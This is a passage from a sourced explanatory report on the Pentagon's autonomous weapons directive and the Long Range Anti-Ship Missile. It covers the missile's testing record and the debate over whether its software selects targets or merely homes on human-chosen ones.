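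This rule does not clearly cover a missile fired from a crewed bomber, because the directive lists munitions separately from platforms. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has much the same effect. A missile designed to choose a new target when its link fails is not intended to attack only targets an operator selected, so it does not qualify for the exemption.

### The senior review

Any other weapon needs approval from three officials before formal development and again before it enters service: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary in charge of acquisition and technology, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer.

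Before development, the three officials must confirm that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and guards against failure and tampering. They must also confirm that the programme has a plan for realistic tests and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before the weapon enters service, the officials must confirm that the tests, training and controls have achieved what was planned, and lawyers must complete a full review.

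In "cases of urgent military operational need", the three officials who review autonomous weapons can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive every review requirement except the legal review. The directive does not define an urgent need.

People who know the process disagree about how demanding it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls it "incredibly rigorous", while Horowitz describes a simple checklist based on rules that already existed. Both descriptions can be right, because most of the criteria are standard for any weapon, but few programme managers would want to have to persuade three such senior people twice.

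Horowitz also stresses that the directive does not restrict research, experiments or prototypes, because a weapon first needs approval when it is about to enter formal development. The New York Times sentence of 2016 was about missiles the Pentagon "has tested", and the Pentagon would not have needed senior review to test an experimental missile that chose its own targets.

### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

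The directive is not a ban, because it allows weapons outside the exemptions if the three officials approve them "before formal development and again before fielding". In Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019), Scharre said of the policy, "It's not a red light." The reporter compared it to a stop sign, where a driver halts, looks and may then go.

The Department of Defense's original directive was set to expire on 21 November 2022 unless renewed, and some readers thought it imposed a ten-year moratorium. A Pentagon spokesman told Gubrud that the policy was "not a moratorium on anything" and that such expiry dates were routine.

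The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop." When Breaking Defense used it in a question in 2019, Pentagon spokeswoman Elissa Smith advised against suggesting that the Pentagon had set requirements in those terms. The closest requirement to that is that a weapon must stop or ask for human input when it cannot finish an attack in the intended time, and a missile without a data link can comply by stopping.

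Horowitz says many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited. This misunderstanding may have restrained the services more than the rules themselves did.

### Two missiles, two routes to approval

Suppose the Navy wants two new missiles with the same engine, warhead and seeker, both launched from crewed aircraft. A pilot assigns one missile a single ship, such as a destroyer that a patrol aircraft has just reported. The other missile is instructed to hit any warship it finds in a certain area of sea.

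| Step | "Hit this destroyer" | "Hit any warship in this area" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the directive apply? | Yes, it is a guided munition | Yes, it is a guided munition |
| Must it meet the standard of human judgment and the testing rules? | Yes | Yes |
| Has an operator selected the target? | Yes, one ship | No, only a type of ship and an area |
| Category | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Does an exemption apply? | Yes | No, because it is lethal and does not defend a base or ship |
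| Approval before formal development | Ordinary process | Ordinary process and three senior officials |
| Approval before entering service | Ordinary process | Ordinary process and the same three officials |

Which review route a missile takes depends on who selected the target. The missile sent against the destroyer still has to find the ship, but the Pentagon treats that as homing rather than target selection. The managers of the other missile would have to explain how a commander exercises judgment over an attack on a ship that nobody has yet identified. They might point to the commander's knowledge of the area, a list of permitted ship types and a time limit after which the missile ditches in the sea, and the three officials could accept that explanation.

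The managers could also try to avoid the review. If intelligence showed that the only warships in the area belonged to one enemy squadron, they could argue that the squadron was a "specific target group" that an operator had selected. The 2012 directive did not define the term, so the argument would not have been absurd.

Since the two missiles are physically the same, a pilot could also give the destroyer missile the other missile's instruction. The directive covers this case by barring regional commanders from using or modifying a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. Commanders have to enforce that rule through orders and training, because nothing in the missile stops a pilot from giving it the other instruction.

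The case is harder when the report on the destroyer is old, as reports for the anti-ship Tomahawk often were. The missile may then have to choose between several warships it meets, much as the other missile would, but the crew's intention still qualifies it for the easier approval route.

### The public record of reviews to 2019

In March 2019, more than six years after Carter signed the directive, the Pentagon's Smith told Breaking Defense that no weapon had "been required to undergo the Senior Review". The Congressional Research Service (2019) wrote the same month that the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons, so none had gone through the review.

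Both statements could be true even if some American weapons could choose their own targets. Whether a weapon needs review depends on how the Pentagon classifies it, and the three officials do not review weapons it calls semi-autonomous. In 2023, Breaking Defense revisited Smith's statement and wrote that it could mean either that no weapon had met the conditions for a review or that every weapon that met them had received a waiver. Smith had been asked whether the waiver might cover secret weapons. The reporter took her reply as a denial, but her words do not rule out that possibility.

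Weak procedures could also explain the record. Scharre notes that the old purchasing process had, in effect, "no box to check" that would make officials ask whether a weapon needed the review. He told Breaking Defense that it was not clear whom a programme manager should contact to start a review. A weapon could have missed its review because nobody raised the question, though there is no public evidence that this happened.

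The Pentagon has since become less open about these reviews. By 2023 it refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported. The review requirement was still in force in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

### Is the semi-autonomous category a loophole?

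In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gubrud (2015) argued that most of the important new weapons would never face the senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon may have every technical ability of an autonomous one, including searching for targets, identifying them and ranking them, as long as it is not allowed to select them. But an operator can make the selection before the search begins, and the directive does not specify whether to select targets by name, type, location or behaviour. Gubrud feared that the interpretation of selection would grow more permissive as the technology improved. His leading example was the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous.

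Gubrud also rejected the idea that such a missile merely carries out a human decision. Its software compares radar and infrared signals with stored descriptions and calculates how well they match. Designers can set a high threshold for attack, but if they demanded certainty, the missile would never hit anything. At some point the software has to treat an uncertain image as the ship a distant person had in mind, and Gubrud called that a decision.

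Other critics shared parts of this view. Gubrud quotes his colleague Heather Roff, who called the line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "a distinction without a difference". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has campaigned for a ban, questioned the reliance on intent, asking Breaking Defense whether rivals should judge an American programme by what officials say it will do or by what it could become.

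Scharre, who had led the drafting, and Horowitz, who joined the argument as an academic, replied to Gubrud, naming him in a footnote. If a seeker makes a weapon autonomous, they wrote, then autonomous weapons have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and the whole debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". They gave the example of the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews found a ship before launching the Wren, because sending it into empty ocean to look for one would have wasted a torpedo.

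To make the line clearer, the two proposed defining an autonomous weapon as one intended to attack targets "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged". This definition focuses on what the person decided at launch and avoids the question of whether a machine can decide anything. Gubrud thought it clarified very little, since even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous if a human had specified its target. He preferred to call any weapon autonomous once it operates without further human intervention, and then to exempt older or less worrying types by name. When it came to the Wren, he replied that the concern was about the future.

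Gubrud's definition is easier to apply, because an inspector would not need to know what anyone intended. But it puts a short-range homing torpedo in the same category as a drone that hunts for hours, and leaves the difficult distinctions to the list of exemptions. Scharre and Horowitz explain the ordinary homing missile better, by comparing the American HARM, which homes on radars, with the Israeli Harpy. A HARM flies up to 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 km/h, so it has about four and a half minutes to find a radar, and a pilot who fires it without a particular radar in mind will probably waste it. A Harpy can fly 500 kilometres at 185 km/h, which gives it at least 2.7 hours to search.

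That reasoning weakens as homing missiles fly farther and search wider areas. Crews chose a particular ship as the target for the anti-ship Tomahawk, yet Scharre and Horowitz list the missile with loitering weapons, which they classify as having a human out of the loop. Either they believed that crews used it without a particular ship in mind, or a wide enough search makes a missile autonomous even when someone has chosen its target. The directive does not specify how wide that search must be.

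## The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile: how it finds a ship and what the tests showed

Gubrud's leading example is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. It grew out of an urgent need for a new anti-ship weapon that the US Pacific Fleet declared in 2008, according to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees the testing of American weapons. The Navy had taken its anti-ship Tomahawks off warships 14 years earlier, leaving the Harpoon, which had entered service in 1977.

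### What the Navy and DARPA wanted

In 2009 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, started work on the missile with the Navy and Air Force. DARPA's *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013) explains that modern air defences made it hard to hit a warship from long range, and that a crew might have to launch several missiles at once or rely on radar aircraft and satellites that might not be available.

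DARPA therefore wanted a missile with "reduced dependence" on surveillance platforms, network links and satellite navigation when an enemy was jamming them. The missile still has a GPS receiver and a data link, and uses them when they work. Artie Mabbett, DARPA's programme manager, would not describe the threat in detail to FlightGlobal in 2013, but he hinted that it was enemy electronic warfare.

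The programme began with two designs. One was a much faster missile that would have been developed from scratch, but it was cancelled because of its cost and technical risk. For the other, Lockheed Martin adapted the JASSM-ER, a stealthy air-launched missile for attacking land targets. Mabbett told FlightGlobal that his team had taken a missile that simply followed waypoints and "added brains to it". The additions included a sensor package from BAE Systems, a new data link and software to combine their information. Engineers tested the sensors on a business jet over several months before putting them in a missile.

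The missile weighs 2,400 pounds, carries a 1,000-pound warhead and flies below the speed of sound. Its range is less certain. Defense Media Network's *LRASM* gives 620 miles (1,000 km), the same as the JASSM-ER. Eurasia Review's *U.S. Navy Plans Ship-Killing Missiles For B-52 Fleet* cites a Lockheed fact sheet that gives only "more than 200 nautical miles" (370 km). The true range is probably between the two, because the added sensors take up space inside the missile.

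The farther the missile has to fly, the larger the area it may have to search, as with the anti-ship Tomahawk. At an assumed speed of 900 km/h, a flight of 370 km takes about 25 minutes, by which time a ship making 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,600 square kilometres. For a flight of 1,000 km, which takes 67 minutes, the circle grows to about 12,000 square kilometres. But if the data link delivers an accurate position ten minutes before the missile arrives, the circle is only about 270 square kilometres, however far the missile has flown. Jamming the link therefore makes the ship much harder to find, even if it does not stop the attack.

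### One flight from launch to impact

The Pentagon has published only an outline of the steps in the missile's flight. Suppose an F/A-18 crew has orders to sink a destroyer sailing near a supply ship and a ferry.

Before launch, the aircraft gives the missile what the test office calls an "initial target cue", meaning a place to start looking for the destroyer. The missile also carries a planned route and a library of enemy ships that its software can recognise. So before the missile leaves the aircraft, people have decided which ship it should attack, where it should look and how it should get there.

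During the first part of the flight, the missile follows its waypoints. It navigates with a GPS receiver designed to resist jamming and with an inertial system, which works out the missile's position from its own movements and needs no outside signal. The inertial system's errors build up over time, so if the missile loses GPS, its estimate of its position gradually becomes less accurate. People can send the missile new information through the data link as it flies. If the destroyer has turned north, an update can change where the missile starts to search. Without an update, the missile uses the last position it received for the ship.

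If the missile detects transmissions along its route from an enemy radar that planners did not know about, it can change course by itself to avoid the radar, according to Hindustan Times' *US B-2 bombers equipped with LRASM*. The detour may change the missile's arrival time, but it does not change its assigned target.

As the missile approaches the search area, it relies on a passive radio sensor, which detects signals such as radar without transmitting any that could reveal the missile. BAE Systems (2013) wrote that the sensor can detect targets among many other signals and calculate their precise locations. Radars differ in frequency and pulse timing, so software can compare a signal with stored examples to identify the type of radar that produced it.

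Here the missile has to tell the destroyer from the other two ships. A destroyer's air-defence radar should be easy to distinguish from a ferry's navigation radar. Two destroyers of the same class are much harder to tell apart because they carry the same equipment, so the software would need other information, such as where each ship is. Defense Media Network wrote that operators could reliably hit specific types of ship, "potentially down to individual hull numbers", but the published test results do not show that the missile can identify an individual ship.

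The destroyer's captain could also switch off the radar, which would have defeated the anti-ship Tomahawk's passive receiver too. In the test office's outline, the newer missile flies towards the initial cue until the radio sensor "identifies and locates the target ship". The outline does not cover a ship that never transmits. With its radar off, though, the destroyer may not notice the missile until very late.

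After the radio sensor locates the destroyer, the missile homes in on it and descends to low altitude, where the ship's radar has more difficulty detecting it. An infrared seeker guides the last part of the flight. It produces an image from the ship's heat, and software compares the image with stored ones and steers the missile towards a chosen point on the ship. The image also allows a second check that the target is the right one. The Harpoon and the anti-ship Tomahawk had no such final check. Defense Media Network reports that during the Cold War, anti-ship missiles more than once missed their planned targets, or followed decoys, and then hit other vessels.

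### The test with three ships

The first prototype flew on 27 August 2013. A B-1B bomber from Dyess Air Force Base in Texas released it over the Point Mugu sea range, off southern California, and an F/A-18 followed it. DARPA wrote that the missile flew a planned route for about half the distance and then switched to autonomous guidance. It detected a moving, uncrewed 260-foot ship, guided itself to the ship and hit it with an inert warhead.

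DARPA mentioned only the one ship. Lockheed Martin (2013) likewise referred to "the maritime target", and BAE Systems to "a moving surface ship", although BAE added that it had designed the sensor for attacks within a group of ships. Defense Media Network gives a fuller account, with three moving target ships. Each carried stacks of cargo containers, to make it look like an escort vessel, and transmitters that imitated enemy radars. The missile detected all three from their transmissions, identified the one the testers had assigned and locked on to it with the infrared seeker. It struck within several feet of the planned point, just below the simulated bridge.

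These accounts are compatible, because the shorter ones describe only the ship the missile hit. Mabbett's words also support the version with three ships. Defense Media Network quotes him as saying the missile "detected all the targets" and engaged only the one his team had told it to. The published accounts of the next test, in November, contain nothing comparable.

In 2014 the New York Times described a missile that lost contact with its operators and then picked one of three ships. This was therefore most likely the August flight. The loss of contact is harder to confirm, because Lockheed said the missile switched to autonomous guidance after passing all its planned waypoints, and neither Lockheed nor DARPA mentioned a failed or jammed link.

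The August flight is good evidence that the sensors and software could work together in a real missile, but weaker evidence of how well the missile recognises ships. A missile that picked one of the three ships at random would have hit the right one a third of the time. All three were transmitting, so the test did not involve a silent target, and none of the accounts mentions jamming or neutral ships. Defense Media Network does not explain how much the transmitters differed. If each imitated a different radar, the sensor could have told the ships apart fairly easily, but if all three were alike, the software must have used the ships' positions or shapes, which would be more impressive.

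### The tests of November 2013 and February 2015

On 12 November 2013, another B-1B from the same squadron released a second prototype at Point Mugu. This time the missile received new target information through its data link as it flew along its waypoints, according to Lockheed Martin. It then switched to autonomous guidance, identified the target with its own sensors, descended, verified the target and hit it. DARPA's *LRASM Prototype Scores 2nd Successful Flight Test* (2013) adds that the warhead was inert and that both flights met all their objectives.

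The Navy adopted the missile as a formal programme in February 2014. A third flight followed on 4 February 2015, again from a B-1B at Point Mugu, but this one tested low-altitude flight and obstacle avoidance. Near the end, the missile detected an object the testers had placed in its path, tracked it and flew around it. DARPA's *LRASM Prototype is Three-for-Three on Successful Flight Tests* (2015) does not mention a ship, so "three-for-three" refers to successful flights, not to ships the missile recognised. Defense Daily reported that the missile also received target updates during the flight, which DARPA left out.

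| | 27 August 2013 | 12 November 2013 | 4 February 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target ships | Three, all moving and transmitting | One moving ship mentioned | None mentioned |
| Updates through the data link | None mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Switch to autonomous guidance | About halfway to the target | After the planned waypoints | Not described |
| Warhead | Inert | Inert | Not described |
| Result | Hit the assigned ship | Hit the ship | Avoided an obstacle |

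Lockheed also fired the missile from the kind of vertical launcher that Navy ships use, starting with a launch on land at White Sands, New Mexico, in September 2013. Those firings were meant to show that the booster and launcher worked. In October 2016, the New York Times wrote that the Pentagon had tested missiles that can decide what to attack. At that point, the published evidence of this missile picking out one ship among several came from a single flight.

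### Into service before the full tests

The combat version of the missile first flew on 17 August 2017, and it too hit a moving ship after launch from a B-1B. Lockheed Martin's *LRASM Tactical Configuration Takes First Flight from USAF B-1B* (2017) describes almost the same sequence as the company's 2013 releases. The one notable difference is that it says the missile switched to "mid-course guidance" after its last waypoint, while the earlier releases called this phase "autonomous guidance". The change of wording is not evidence that the missile worked differently.

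By then the Navy had done much of the development work without launching a missile. Engineers had mounted the radio sensor, the infrared seeker and the missile's control unit in a Sabreliner jet and completed 54 test runs. They had also flown the seeker on a helicopter.

In fiscal 2018 (October 2017 to September 2018), the Navy and the Air Force launched eight missiles from the B-1B in six tests. DOT&E reported that the missile had hit its target ships "with limitations", but did not publicly explain what they were. The missile then reached early operational capability on the B-1B, which meant crews could use it before it had finished its full programme of tests. DOT&E dates this to October 2018 in one report and December 2018 in another. The missile reached the same stage on the Navy's F/A-18E/F in November 2019, after three more tests with four missiles.

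DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, the missile's entry in the office's fiscal 2019 report, states that the flights had not taken place "in realistic operational environments". Two pieces of hardware had also failed during testing, and the programme had addressed both failures. A year later, DOT&E wrote that tests of the first version had "limited operational realism" and mentioned several hardware and software failures that the Navy was still working on. The office wanted the Navy to test the next version, 1.1, under the full range of conditions that crews could expect in a war.

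The Navy again put the missile into service before its operational test. It decided in early 2023 to field version 1.1 and did so that November, but it began collecting data for the test only in July 2024, before the test office had approved a plan. According to DOT&E, the flights up to that point were flown under "benign environmental and threat conditions". They showed that the missile could hit a ship in those conditions, but there was too little data to judge how effective it would be in combat. A shot in July 2024 was supposed to measure how much damage the missile does, but the instruments failed to record the data the testers needed.

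The Navy did things in this order because the Pacific Fleet had declared an urgent need in 2008. A missile that hits ships in good conditions may still be better than an old Harpoon. But crews have had the missile since 2018 without a public assessment of how well it recognises ships in realistic combat conditions.

### Why the simulations matter

Each missile costs more than $3 million, so few navies would fire dozens of them to test how they behave in crowded waters. The US Navy therefore relies on computer simulations to estimate how the missile would perform in different weather, against different defences and near other ships. Testers must first accredit a simulation, which means confirming that its results match real flights closely enough to trust.

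The test office warned early on, in its reports for fiscal 2017 and 2018, that the Navy was struggling to model the missile's radio sensor correctly. The sensor identifies and locates the target ship, so an error in the model could affect the results on target recognition.

In August and September 2022 the Navy fired three missiles with inert warheads at moving, crewless targets, partly to gather data for the simulation. According to DOT&E, the Navy still had too little flight data to accredit the simulation that year. In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E listed accreditation as unfinished and asked for more realistic threats in future flights, so that the Navy could check the simulation against the results. Until the Navy makes such flights, little real evidence supports simulations of the missile in heavily defended or jammed areas.

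DARPA started the programme to produce a missile that could cope with jamming. The test office's public reports up to fiscal 2024 do not describe a live flight in which the missile did so. The classified reports may contain such results, and the lack of a public demonstration does not mean the missile would fail.

Software changes also make the older tests less informative. DOT&E wrote in its fiscal 2021 report that the targeting algorithms were likely to have "the greatest effect on missile performance", and the Navy has kept changing them. A missile that entered service in 2023 may look much like the prototype that picked out one of three ships ten years earlier, but its software may recognise ships differently, for better or worse.

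### Four missiles at one ship

In March 2024, F/A-18F aircraft launched four missiles of version 1.1 at a single moving target. The test office describes the salvo as a successful engagement. Three of the missiles had spent time on an aircraft carrier the year before to check that they could withstand conditions at sea. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Navy Shoots Four LRASMs in ‘Graduation Exercise’* reported the test in April.

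The test attracted attention because four missiles might share information and divide the work of an attack. New Atlas' *Four long-range anti-ship missiles team up in historic test* opens with an imaginary battle, set in the next decade, in which the missiles lose their links to headquarters, update one another and find the weakest point in the enemy's defences. The article presents this as essentially what Lockheed and the Navy were working towards.

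Much less is known about the real flight. The Navy, citing operational security, would not tell The War Zone whether the missiles had come from different directions. The published facts about the March test also don't show whether the missiles worked together. Hindustan Times reports that they can, but four missiles can also hit one ship without exchanging information if each has the same target and arrives at the right time.

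The test also appears to have involved only one ship, based on the test office's description. It therefore adds little evidence on whether the missile can pick out an assigned ship from a group, and none on whether several missiles can sensibly divide a group of ships among themselves.

### Production and use to December 2026

The services ordered the first 23 production missiles in July 2017. The Navy received its 500th missile in December 2026, according to *LRASM*, an article by Dimitratos (2026) on the Greek defence site Onalert. The Air Force's fiscal 2025 budget request planned for the purchase of 549 missiles by fiscal 2029, up from 27 in fiscal 2024, when each cost $3.24 million. The Navy requested 177 missiles for fiscal 2027, for nearly $1 billion, Army Recognition reported.

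More types of aircraft are to carry the missile. Lockheed and the Navy finished a first phase of flight tests on the F-35C in April 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe. In October, the Navy announced plans to fit the missile to the B-52 bomber. Australia has bought it for its own F/A-18Fs.

In June 2026 the Air Force revealed that the B-2 stealth bomber could also use the missile (D'Urso, 2026, *B-2 Spirit Stealth Bomber Employs AGM-158C LRASM in SINKEX*). A B-2 had fired one at the former USS *Juneau*, a retired amphibious ship, north of the Mariana Islands during the exercise Valiant Shield. The Air Force gave no details of how the missile found the ship. A retired ship presumably has no working radar, so either the organisers put a transmitter on board or the missile managed without radar signals from its target. The second would show that the missile can find a ship that is not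 emitting radar signals, but the published facts do not show which happened.

The Navy has been developing another version, C-3, which is supposed to have a longer range, an updated library of enemy ships and a data link that works beyond the line of sight. The link could significantly increase human control by letting people much farther away correct the missile's information or perhaps call off the attack. In 2024 the Navy planned to have C-3 ready for early use between July and September 2026, two years later than first intended, because of additions to the programme. It had already dropped an early plan to let the missile attack targets on land as well, in favour of the longer range and better library.

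BAE Systems has also improved the radio sensor in missiles already on order. Naval Today's *BAE Systems completes RF sensor deliveries for LRASM* (November 2026) reported that the company had upgraded the sensor's software without changing the hardware and had tested the new software extensively. The announcement included no details of how the upgrade affects target recognition.

All the firings in these reports, from the first prototype to the B-2's shot at the *Juneau*, were tests or exercises, although the services might not announce a use in combat straight away. A war would probably be the first time the missile had to find a ship whose crew was trying to hide it, among vessels that nobody had placed there for a test.

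### What is secret about target recognition

The test office says that the details of the problems with modelling the radio sensor are classified, as are its reports assessing the missile's performance. It issued classified reports on the first version in September 2018 and early 2020, and on version 1.1 in April 2023. Its public summaries give no figures for how often the missile identifies the right ship or mistakes one ship for another.

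Other facts are missing from the public accounts but are not explicitly described as classified. For example, the target library includes enemy ships, but it is not known whether it also includes merchant ships, ferries and friendly warships. This matters because the software could recognize a ferry and rule it out if the library included ferries. Otherwise, it would have to compare the ferry with enemy ships and judge whether any match was close enough.

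The public accounts also leave out what the missile does when its sensors disagree. For instance, the radio sensor may indicate the destroyer while the infrared image looks more like the supply ship beside it. The missile might search again, fly on until it runs out of fuel and falls into the sea, or attack the better match. The accounts don't give the threshold for how closely a ship must resemble the assigned target before the software treats it as that target. A stricter threshold would make the missile more likely to fail to attack the destroyer, but less likely to hit the supply ship or the ferry.

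## Whether the missile chooses its own target

In November 2014, the week diplomats from dozens of countries met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, John Markoff described one of the missile's test flights in the New York Times. He wrote that the bomber's pilots directed the missile at first, but that it broke off contact halfway to its destination. Then, "without human oversight, the missile decided which of three ships to attack", and it struck an unmanned 260-foot freighter.

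Markoff's "bright fall day" suggests the November 2013 test, but he was most likely describing the August flight, in which the missile attacked the ship, out of three, that the test team had assigned to it. His use of the word "decided" matters more than the date.

### The official answer

According to Markoff, the Pentagon maintained that the missile is only semi-autonomous and that people are sufficiently involved in its targeting decisions. DARPA and Lockheed Martin would not tell him how the missile selects targets because that information is secret.

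Lockheed wrote on its website, which Scharre quotes in *Army of None*, that the missile can use rough position data "to find and destroy its predefined target" when an enemy is jamming it. Scharre points out that "predefined" is ambiguous. The missile is semi-autonomous if a person has chosen a specific ship, but autonomous if a person has chosen only a general class, such as enemy ships, and lets the missile search for them over a wide area.

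He finds the answer in a video simulation that Lockheed posted online. A satellite locates a group of enemy ships and relays their position to an American destroyer. A sailor looks at the ships on a console and presses a button to launch two missiles at the enemy cruiser. A fighter aircraft fires a third missile at a destroyer in the same group. The missiles then enter an area without GPS or communications, where they detour around two threats that the planners had not foreseen. Near the end, the video shows five numbered objects detected by one missile's sensors. The software narrows the area where the target could be until it contains only three of them, scans those three and selects number 24, with a caption that reads "Criteria match".

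Scharre concludes that the missile does not choose its own target. He considers the launch the critical moment, because people are firing at a cruiser and a destroyer that they have already tracked and identified. The missile only confirms which object is which. He describes the human as "in the loop" because he counts the satellite, the ship, the crew and the missile as one weapon system. That use of the phrase is defensible, but on a long flight the crew might launch the missile an hour before its software picks out number 24.

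Gubrud watched the same video and described a weapon that identifies the ship it will attack among others nearby while out of contact with any human decision-maker. The two men do not disagree about what the video shows. It is an advertisement and does not explain how the software narrows five objects to three. It presents one way of using the missile, so it cannot rule out others.

### From "autonomous" to "semi-autonomous"

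In 2013 the organisations behind the missile used the word "autonomous" freely. DARPA announced in September that it was developing an "autonomous, precision-guided" missile, which had "autonomously detected" its target in a test flight. BAE Systems called the flight a "first-of-its-kind autonomous missile test". According to Scharre, Lockheed's website used the word three times to describe the missile.

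DARPA and Lockheed then changed how they described the weapon. A DARPA programme page written after the February 2015 test called it a "semi-autonomous, air-launched anti-ship missile". Scharre reports that Lockheed made a similar change in several places after Markoff's article appeared, and later removed "semiautonomous" as well. By the time Scharre wrote his book, the company mentioned only "precision routing and guidance" and "advanced guidance".

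A change in the missile is the least likely explanation. The later page still includes DARPA's 2013 promise of less dependence on outside platforms and links, and adds that the missile is better at telling targets apart. Removing its ability to search without outside help would have meant dropping the programme's main purpose. Scharre also presumes that the missile worked as before. The engineers could, however, have made a smaller change that fits both descriptions, such as a software rule against attacking any ship that nobody has assigned as a target.

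New definitions cannot explain the change either, because the Pentagon's directive took effect in November 2012, nine months before the first flight. But DARPA was probably using "autonomous" in the engineers' sense in 2013. In its announcement, it contrasted "autonomous guidance", in which the missile steers by its own sensors, with following a planned route. A missile that steers by its own sensors can still be semi-autonomous under the directive, so both labels could have been correct at the same time.

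In December 2013, at a DARPA robotics competition near Miami, Gubrud asked officials whether the missile was an autonomous weapon. They did not answer. Two months later the Navy made the missile a formal programme, and that label began to have practical consequences, because an autonomous weapon of this kind would have needed approval from three senior officials. One of them, Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, told Scharre that the Pentagon had not had any weapon "even remotely close to autonomously lethal".

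Lockheed made its first change after the Times article, which suggests that publicity was the reason. It is less clear whether DARPA changed its page to follow the Navy's paperwork, in response to the article, or both. The label changed while the stated purpose stayed almost the same, but the documents do not show what the software was allowed to do in 2013 or in 2015.

### Homing or selecting

The official answer, that the missile does not choose its own target, depends on treating target recognition as part of homing. On this view, a person has already chosen a ship, and the missile's sensors and software only correct for how far the ship has moved since. The opposing view is that software selects a target when it decides which object matches a description, whichever ship the crew intended to hit.

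Horowitz and Scharre defended the homing view a week after Markoff's article. In *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), which introduces their Politico article, they accused some activists of blurring the line between "killer robots" and "merely 'smart weapons'". They feared that a ban on autonomous weapons would also cover precision-guided weapons, which they credited with greatly reducing civilian casualties.

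In their paper of February 2015, Scharre and Horowitz suggested replacing the disputed terms. They would call a weapon "human-targeted" if a person had chosen its specific target and "self-targeted" if it chose its own. A human-targeted missile could have very sophisticated recognition software, which they argue might even help it hit the ship that the crew meant. The argument did not depend on autonomous weapons being a distant prospect. Writing alone, Horowitz (2016) acknowledged that simple ones were "already possible".

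Scharre gave a firm verdict in his book, but he had sounded less certain when Markoff interviewed him four years earlier. "It's valid to ask if this crosses the line," he said.

Gubrud focuses on what the missile does after launch. He told Markoff that it would be "operating autonomously when it searches for the enemy fleet". In his own article he added that doing what its crew intended does not make a weapon semi-autonomous and only means that "it hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". He compares the missile to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows and take them for real things. The missile has radar signals and an infrared image, and it can aim only at whatever produced them, because it never has access to the ship that a distant person selected.

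Peter Asaro and Gubrud both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Asaro co-founded. Asaro asked Markoff whether these were "human-designated targets" or whether the systems were "automatically deciding what is a target". The Pentagon could answer Asaro by showing that a person designates every ship. That would not satisfy Gubrud, because the software would still have to decide which object was the designated ship.

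### Three cases

If a crew fires from several hundred kilometres away and jamming then cuts the data link, how much the missile chooses depends on what the crew told it and what has happened at sea since.

#### One named ship

The crew assigns the missile a particular destroyer, which a patrol aircraft reported a few minutes earlier. When the missile arrives, the destroyer is still in the area, near a supply ship and a ferry.

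The homing view fits this case well. People have chosen the ship, and the missile can home in on the wrong one, just as a postman can deliver a letter to the wrong house without having chosen the addressee. The crew could also consider the circumstances of this attack, such as how close the ferry was when the aircraft reported the destroyer.

Gubrud can still say that the software decides, because it has to accept one object and reject two. But people fixed the correct answer in advance. Saying that the missile chose its target, without mentioning that people had assigned that target, would overstate the missile's freedom.

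#### Any ship of a class

In another hypothetical case, the crew has no particular ship in mind and programs the missile to attack any destroyer of a certain class in a stretch of sea. Two such destroyers are there, and the missile hits the nearer one.

The dispute largely disappears in this case because no person chose that destroyer over the other, so the missile cannot have been homing on a ship that a person had selected. By Scharre's own test of the word "predefined", the missile is an autonomous weapon if the area is wide. Gubrud would forbid any autonomous system to look for "generic target classes".

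The missile seems to have much of the equipment for such an attack. It carries a library of enemy ships, and its radio sensor can recognise types of radar. This does not establish that its software would accept the instruction, and no published account of a test describes a launch of this kind. Scharre and Horowitz warn against judging a weapon by its seeker alone, since a homing missile may also be able to recognise only a class of target. They consider the whole system and its intended use, which outsiders largely cannot verify.

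#### A similar ship in the assigned ship's place

The crew again assigns one destroyer, but the report is old. The destroyer has left the search area, and a sister ship with the same radar and outline has entered it. The missile finds a good match and attacks the sister ship.

Judged by the crew's intention, the missile is still a semi-autonomous weapon, and it has made a mistake. But its software has done what it would have done if the assigned ship had stayed. It received the same kind of signals, compared them with the same stored description and reached the same result. The missile attacked a ship that nobody chose, instead of the assigned one, only because of where the two ships sailed.

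Better recognition would not necessarily help. Suppose, for illustration, that the assigned destroyer is still in the area in 80 of 100 attacks and a sister ship is there in 25 of 100, regardless of where the assigned ship is. The missile recognises the class perfectly but cannot tell the two ships apart.

| Ships in the search area | Attacks out of 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned ship only | 60 | Hits the assigned ship |
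| Both ships | 20 | Hits either, so about 10 on each |
| Sister ship only | 5 | Hits the sister ship |
| Neither | 15 | Finds no match |

The missile would hit the wrong ship 15 times in 85, or about 18 per cent of the time, even while identifying the class correctly every time. Position data would reduce these errors when both ships are present. When only the sister ship is there, the missile would need a feature that distinguishes one hull from another, or a rule to break off the attack if the matching ship is too far from where the assigned ship could be.

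A Harpoon anti-ship missile made a cruder mistake of this kind in 1988, Markoff writes, when an Indian freighter strayed onto the range during a Navy test and the missile homed in on it instead of the target. The Harpoon had no warhead, but it hit the freighter's bridge and killed a crew member. The missile's guidance system had selected a ship the Navy had not chosen, at a point when no person was choosing between the freighter and the target, though it would be odd to say that the Harpoon had "decided" to attack in any rich sense.

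How much hitting the wrong ship matters depends on the war. An admiral fighting an entire navy may not mind if the missile hits another destroyer of the same class. If a government has authorised an attack on one ship in retaliation for something that ship did, hitting another could widen the conflict. A ship of the same class may also belong to a country that is not in the war.

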